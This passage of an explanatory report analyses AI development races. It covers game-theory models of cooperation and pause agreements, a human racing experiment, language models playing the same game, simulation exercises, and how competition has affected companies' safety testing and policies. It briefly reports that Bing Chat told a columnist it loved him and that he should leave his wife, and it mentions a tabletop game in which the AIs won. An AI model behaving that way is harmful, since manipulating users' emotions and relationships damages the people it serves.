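In the middle region nothing in the model determines whether firms race or pace. Askell and colleagues approach the same problem through the payoffs in a two-by-two table like the one in the first section. Let a company receive a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates and d if neither does. If it thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

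pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation is therefore more likely when each side trusts its rival more (higher p), gains more when both cooperate (higher a), loses less from cooperating alone (higher b), gains less from exploiting a rival's restraint (lower c) and fares worse when nobody cooperates (lower d).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, where a, b, c and d are 3, 0, 4 and 2, no amount of trust makes going slow the better choice. If the reward for exploiting a slow rival fell from 4 to 2, a company should go slow when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 67 percent. If going slow alone also brought 1 instead of 0, for example because customers pay more for a safer product, the threshold would drop to 50 percent. In the original game, a fine of 2 on every company that goes fast would reduce both c and d, making going slow the better choice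 at any level of trust above zero.

A company that shows more trust also gives its rival a reason to trust it in return, and visible distrust prompts distrust, so information about a company's intentions and actions matters as well as the payoffs. Repeated dealings help, since a company can build trust early and has to fear retaliation later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, because a company that expects one decisive advance has little reason to care about later rounds. Close competitors also find it harder to cooperate, since each gains more by breaking the cooperation.

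Proposed remedies include correcting false beliefs about rivals, joint research on shared problems and opening development to outside oversight. Industries have also tried to regulate themselves, with uneven success. Observers generally rate the American nuclear power industry's inspection body above the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

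The five factors are more a checklist than a prediction because they leave out the size of the payoffs. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation is a matter of degree and that a company may neglect safety without deciding to. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word, in which case they don't know what to respond to.

### Why an agreed pause becomes harder to keep

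Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such a pause could last if each country would keep to it only while it found doing so worthwhile.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the second source weakens as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to draw level. Let G be the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning. With constant a and δ, the follower catches up after

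ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that this would take about 12 months. For a follower six months behind, that estimate holds only if 81 percent of its progress at the start comes from the leader. Nobody has measured this share.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but each can still start a secret programme. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly resumes and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the other country detects the secret programme in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. At that level, a secret programme would still succeed about two times in three, so monitoring that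 is just enough to deter a rational government doesn't offer much protection against a reckless one.

Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, because that is what each gains from cooperating. How much monitoring they need depends on how soon a secret programme would overtake the leader. This time shrinks during the pause, because chips and data centres keep accumulating. A programme that starts two years into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but far more compute. The detection rate in the table is the expected number of detections per month while a secret programme runs.

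| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff from the agreement falls below 1.0, which is what each country would get from a race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Committing both countries to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, raises the limit to 25.5 months because cooperation becomes more valuable. The section on verification covers how inspectors would detect a secret programme.

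Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, would catch up in 4.4 months. With Gan's monitoring costs, the two could not start an agreement, although they could at half the cost. If two countries have equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so they can agree only if a short lead is worth little. If a lead has to reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement lasts 12.4 months.

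Two assumptions matter more than these exact dates. One is that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious loss. In Gan's calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only the final stage mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The other is that governments think a race is dangerous but survivable. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. The underlying scenario uses 80 percent, and at that level a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. Greater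 danger always favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's it can remove the penalty that deters cheating.

### When one country's caution raises the risk for all

Without an agreement, a country can still slow its own companies. Gan calculates that if it held them to the common rule of putting 0.06 percent of compute into research while a foreign rival continued at full speed, the rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, the leading country would have to put at least 0.85 percent of its compute into research, and even then the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be 72 percent.

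The table compares several domestic rules when the foreign follower races. In the first column, the danger from both countries' systems ends once one country completes the takeoff period. In the second, the other country carries on and its systems remain dangerous.

| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
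| None | 80% | 99% |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Research must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

If we ignore the follower, the cap lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and requiring older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both rules raise the global risk in the first column. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with only half as much progress in safety. Fixed shares of compute instead spread the delay over the whole period.

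The second column doesn't show this increase, because the follower eventually reaches the dangerous level whatever the leader does. The case against slowing down alone and the case that it helps are therefore both weaker than the first column suggests. Both depend on whether the first country to finish could protect everyone from the second.

### The compute that a pause stores up

A common objection to any pause is that compute keeps accumulating while nobody uses it for capability research. When the pause ends, developers could use it all at once, and AI would advance faster than if there had been no pause. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could end this way.

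*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the objection by separating two kinds of danger. The first comes from having a model of a given capability in use and adds up month by month. The second comes from each step to a more capable model and depends on how far AI advances. Only the first kind continues during a pause.

Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while developers wait, but the compute they store up then gets them through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.201. The pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

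This answer to the objection assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year, the objection may be right. Faster progress would give people less time to notice and correct a problem, so the assumption is probably too favourable to a pause.

The better reply is that safety research can continue during the pause, and that developers need not use the stored compute to jump ahead. Compute quadruples in a year in Gan's scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. If it also spends the year of waiting on safety research alone, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But its customers receive nothing for 30 months.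 A developer with spare compute and a close rival would also be tempted to use that compute for capability research, so the limit on research has to continue after the pause to answer the objection.

### When delay lowers the risk

For a short pause, after which developers repeat the path they would have followed, Gan reduces the question to one comparison. Let m be the rate at which safety research lowers later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still to come and w the monthly hazard of standing still. Each month of delay saves

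mA − w,

so it lowers the risk when mA is greater than w. At the start of an 18-month takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, and a month of delay removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. Later on, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model in use is more dangerous. The saving turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if developers move their research compute into safety. If they give it all to customers, it turns negative at month 14.8.

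A later pause can be better than an early one, because more capable models may make safety research more productive and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and a government that waits nine months might lose its chance to impose a pause at all.

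If safety research is useless, slowing down without pausing raises the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points.

The results therefore depend heavily on m, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose its value so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at the effect of strict safety rules. This uncertainty limits what a government can promise. Suppose it promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 0.05 and to delay AI by no more than the 12 months a rival needs to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes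 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so they would need about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, Gan's version of the hazard limit delays AI by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. In either case, a rival that kept going would have taken the lead long before then.

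## Experiments and simulation games

The models in the last two sections assume that developers can work out which choice benefits them most and will make it. Experiments can test whether people in a race behave this way, but only with small stakes and simple rules.

Economists have run contests in laboratories since the 1980s. According to the review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, when a risk can improve their rank or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules of the contest and with whether the person won or lost earlier contests. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) reports a repeated patent race in which the technology was uncertain. Few of these experiments gave players an option that sped them up but added to their danger each round.

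### A race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment based on a game by Han and colleagues in which players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE moves. They recruited people online, gave them a comprehension test and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing another for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

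The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no risk and kept their earnings from the rounds.

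The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
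| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a trust dilemma, because each player does best by matching the other. If we consider only the fixed strategies Safe and Unsafe, a player at 60 percent should choose Safe when it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, a likelihood of 3 percent is enough.

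People behaved almost identically at the two levels. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered the hypothesis that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and the results did not support it. They had also registered the hypothesis that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. To measure these attitudes, they asked participants to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but the picks did not predict how often participants chose Unsafe.

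Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group months later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions. In a simple comparison, its members chose Unsafe significantly more often than members of the other two groups. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that players responded to the level of risk.

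### What predicted a player's next move

The data supported neither hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds that a player chooses Unsafe. A coefficient of β multiplies these odds by e^β. The table gives the results from the fullest version of the regression.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
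|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 1.83 |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 |

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move. For example, a player who chose Safe in the previous round might have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next if its rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, that chance would be 65 percent (odds of 1.83 to 1).

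The size of this effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis gives each pair its own baseline, since some pairs may take more risks than others throughout. With these baselines, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore come from differences between pairs.

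The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). The coefficient is −0.08 if only the rival chose Unsafe in that round, +0.17 if only the player did, and +0.21 if both did. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were therefore somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler regression with one coefficient for all four cases, a lead slightly raises the odds of choosing Unsafe.

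First-round choices only weakly predicted later ones, and the effect was not quite statistically significant in the full version. The link could mean that an early risk influences the rest of the race, or that some people prefer Unsafe from the start.

These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they are hypotheses to test in another experiment. Researchers who try several analyses after their predictions fail are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance. The rivals' moves also were not randomly assigned, and each move depended on everything that had happened before. Researchers could test the patterns better by pairing people with a computer player that starts with Safe or Unsafe at random and checking whether people follow its choice.

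### From paid participants to companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Measuring this effect would require a comparison group that played alone, or one in which coming second paid nearly as well as coming first.

Also, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and only if that player won, whereas in the models of AI races a catastrophe can hit every developer, including careful ones. This difference could bias the result in either direction. Participants bore all the harm from their own risks, which should have made them more careful than a company whose risks mostly harm others. But a rival's recklessness could only make them lose the race, so they had no shared danger to avoid together.

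Companies also have boards, investors, safety staff and years to reconsider, and they can talk to one another, unlike a person playing for £2 over about ten rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to a visible competitor than about how much risk a company would accept.

### How the results compare with the models

Both the experiment and the models suggest that players respond to their rivals. Han and colleagues had assumed that some players copy their opponent's previous move, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe also depends on firms reacting to one another. Copying can keep two careful players careful, but it can also lead both to take risks habitually after one of them does.

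The participants' weak response to danger is harder to reconcile with the models. In the game by Han and colleagues, with the same speed advantage of 1.5, unsafe play takes over at a risk of 60 percent and safe play at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han's newer model has four kinds of players: those who are always Safe, those who are always Unsafe, and two kinds who start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival. At its standard settings, it predicts Unsafe play in 99 percent of choices at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent. The participants chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at those three risk levels.

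The newer model fits the data better if its players are poor at recognising which strategies succeed. At the best-fitting setting, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 50 units more switches to it only 62 percent of the time. Because players switch so unreliably, the model no longer produces the sharp change between 60 and 90 percent.

The models describe what happens after players have had many chances to copy successful strategies. Each participant played only one race and learned only at the end whether a setback had occurred, so their behavior doesn't refute the models. With more races, people might have become more careful at 90 percent. But if a race to transformative AI happens only once, companies may not get many chances to learn either.

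The newer model's results also depend heavily on giving the whole prize to whoever is ahead, even slightly. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, and the other starts with Unsafe and then copies the first. The second player wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it has chosen Unsafe only once, so its chance of a setback is only 10 percent. Always choosing Safe is therefore not stable at any of the three risk levels. If the prize depended on the size of the lead, half a step would gain much less.

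### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself, and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

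Humans and models played in different ways that these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it was for people. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but no single factor strongly predicted its moves. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play among humans and models together, which covered 87 percent of the players' records. All eleven occurred among the humans, while GPT-5-nano and the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two or three.

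In some cases, instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the rules of the game did. Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of the executive they were playing, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-taking description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. The human participants' own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. The two results measure different things, because a description in a prompt is closer to an order than to a personality.

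In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although most of the formal models predict that danger increases steadily as competitors are added. This is weak evidence against the formal models, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

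It is also unclear whether the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, but the test didn't include them. Until they are tested, their choices are poor evidence of how a rational developer would act and can't substitute for the choices of human participants.

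### Games with governments and many companies

Simulation games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but include more of what real decision-makers face. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act for the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 of these games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Unlike the participants in the laboratory, players could try to negotiate a way out of the race.

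The 43 games provide substantial experience, but they are not independent tests of whether countries would cooperate. Facilitators run the games and interpret what happens, and players know that nobody will lose a company or a war. The games are most useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's technology or responding to an unexpected crisis.

The roles that designers write can also decide a game's outcome. In one tabletop exercise in the AI Futures Project's format, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried government, the other players behaved as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily. The two games suggest that a successful pause in such a game depends heavily on assuming a government that wants one and has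 the power to get others to join, but they can't establish that American leadership is necessary.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a narrower format. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and must recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. Researchers can use the exercises to study how one government might decide under pressure, but not whether a rival government would match its restraint, because all the participants play American officials.

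## What competition has done to testing and release

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. Companies seem to have reacted to each other in a similar way after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bing Chat told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and ten days after the preview opened, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

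Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in Bing since late 2020, so ChatGPT did not start the project, though it may have brought the launch forward. The evidence about Bard is better. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the manager in charge of Google's AI reviews had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed the concerns on to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. In both her account and Bloomberg's, people at Google knew about the objections and went ahead, which the dates alone could not show.

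### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and the model that took first place from an OpenAI model was often another OpenAI model. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. The seven-week median therefore exaggerates how often a company loses the lead to a rival.

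Anthropic and OpenAI have released models with nearly equal scores on the index. On 5 February 2026, each released a model that beat the previous best score of 154.7. Anthropic's scored 155.6 and OpenAI's 155.9. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3, a gap much smaller than the index's margin of error. A company in first place therefore has good reason to expect that a rival's next release could overtake it. The index doesn't cover unreleased models, so a company's real lead may be longer or shorter.

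The financial stakes have also grown. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, from April 2025, calls OpenAI a $300 billion company. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in that article that the stock market discourages the companies from slowing down even if they sincerely want to. AI stocks fell after the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing.

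None of this measures competitive pressure directly. Valuations and revenue growth show how much money there is to earn, but not how much of it depends on being first. The fall in AI stocks is also ambiguous, because an industry-wide slowdown would delay every company's earnings, and investors would dislike that even though no company would lose ground to another.

### Shorter tests and late reports

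In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given the people who assess its models just days to do so. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless.

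Such direct testimony about a motive is rare, but it is anonymous and concerns one company. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which a long lead lets a developer take more precautions. The comparison with GPT-4 fits that model, since OpenAI had no close rival when it tested GPT-4, but many other things changed between the two AI systems.

OpenAI gives a technical reason for changing how it tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests to match this "faster cadence". A shorter test may be enough if each new model differs less from the last one. OpenAI also had time to test earlier versions of o3, which it announced almost four months before release. Neither point addresses the testers' complaint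 that the work had become less thorough, and competition may be one reason why OpenAI releases models more often.

Developers have sometimes published safety documentation late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its test results, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model was not at the frontier. Epoch's scores support this claim, with GPT-4.1 at 137.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier, at 141.8. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

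Larger studies find gaps across the industry. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical categories were often missing from more than half. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected 1,493 results that developers had reported on topics such as fairness and environmental impact. Developers published 87 percent of these when they released the model and the rest afterwards. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came a year and a half after the model. Late reports tended to be more thorough, but they came after people had already chosen which models to use.

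Neither study compares the gaps with what rivals were doing at the time. A company without competitors might leave out the same information, because publishing it takes work and may embarrass the company.

### What safety policies say about rivals

Companies have also accounted for competition in their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the tests and safeguards that a dangerous model needs. Under a clause added in April 2025, if OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that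 the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

The clause lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI's standard can fall, but it can't alone make standards fall indefinitely, because OpenAI has to remain more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the number of dangerous systems available grows. Once two companies sell a model that helps people attack computer networks, a third can plausibly argue that its own model adds little risk.

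A less conspicuous provision of OpenAI's framework applies to ordinary decisions. When the company's safety committee judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly that it has done so. A rival's carelessness can therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never invokes the more conspicuous clause.

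The framework also changed more slowly than the models. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after deciding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

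Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause training. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, replaced this with one set of measures that Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

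In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix lists its commitments on how it will respond to competitors. The first two concern models that could produce, in one year, as much AI progress as would take two years at the average speed of 2018 to 2024.

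| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
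| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not commit in any row to a delay when a rival is close behind and careless. It may well face that situation, since the leading companies have been so close in capability. The first commitment ties caution to the size of the lead, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and the second resembles the trust dilemma in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

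This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself gives competition as the reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points to a possible second reason: under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive would exist without rivals, although a company loses more by pausing when it has them.

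### Models that developers held back

Companies have delayed or limited the release of some finished models despite competition. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations instead of the public. Mark Zuckerberg said that September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company's safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

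OpenAI has also accepted an increase of about 20 percent in compute costs from its new safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). No rule imposed the same cost on its rivals.

Companies sometimes cite such restraint as evidence of competitive pressure. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI also said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Nobody outside the company has measured that disadvantage, and OpenAI has a reason to emphasise it because it wants the standards.

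These cases show that a leading developer can tolerate some delay. They are weaker evidence about the speed of research, because a company can delay a release without slowing its research. A company may also have commercial reasons to restrict a model, such as a shortage of chips or fear of liability. Several of the delays came after tests or incidents had made a danger hard to ignore. Competition could still make companies put less effort into looking for dangers nobody has noticed yet.

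Some people inside the companies think the restraint is far too small. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Both know more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions, but they were judging the risk and didn't separate the effects of rivalry and ambition.

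Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that the companies want to be restrained. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that goes fast only because of its rivals should welcome a rule that binds all of them, so opposing such a rule suggests that it would go fast anyway. But a company may also oppose a rule because it thinks the rule is badly designed, or because a state law doesn't bind its foreign competitors.

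### What timing cannot prove

In Epoch's table, eight companies released models between 7 and 24 April 2026: Z.ai, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With so many launches, almost any release follows a rival's within days, whether or not anybody hurried.

Even if companies consistently release models at about the same time and test them for fewer days, competition may not be the cause. Several companies might learn a new training method at about the same time and so finish better models at about the same time. New software might let them all finish testing in fewer days. Competition may also lead a company to release a finished model sooner without reducing its testing.

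A change to Anthropic's security rules illustrates the difficulty. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. A deadline might explain the change. The dates also fit Anthropic's stated reason, which is that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users misusing the model, and that the few employees able to steal it made little difference to the risk.

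*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* says that direct empirical evidence on racing and safety is limited. No public dataset appears to match how long developers tested each model with when their rivals launched theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition does not necessarily reduce safety, since liability and the value of reliable products can counteract any such reduction, and that researchers have to establish the effects of competition in each setting.

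To measure how competition affects testing, researchers would need to know when each model was ready for testing, how many days and staff hours the tests took, which planned tests the company dropped, and when it published the results. They could then compare the tests a company ran shortly after a rival's surprise launch with those it ran at other times, for models that differ from their predecessors by a similar amount. Surprise launches are more informative than expected ones because a company that expects a rival's launch may start hurrying months before it.

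They would also need a comparison with companies that the launch affected less. Suppose one company's testing period shrinks from 40 days to 25 after a rival's launch, while that of a company in a different market shrinks from 40 to 35 over the same period. Better testing tools or other common trends might then explain 5 of the 15 days lost, and competition the other 10. Developers already have most of these records, and a regulator or outside evaluator could collect them without making the models' technical details public.

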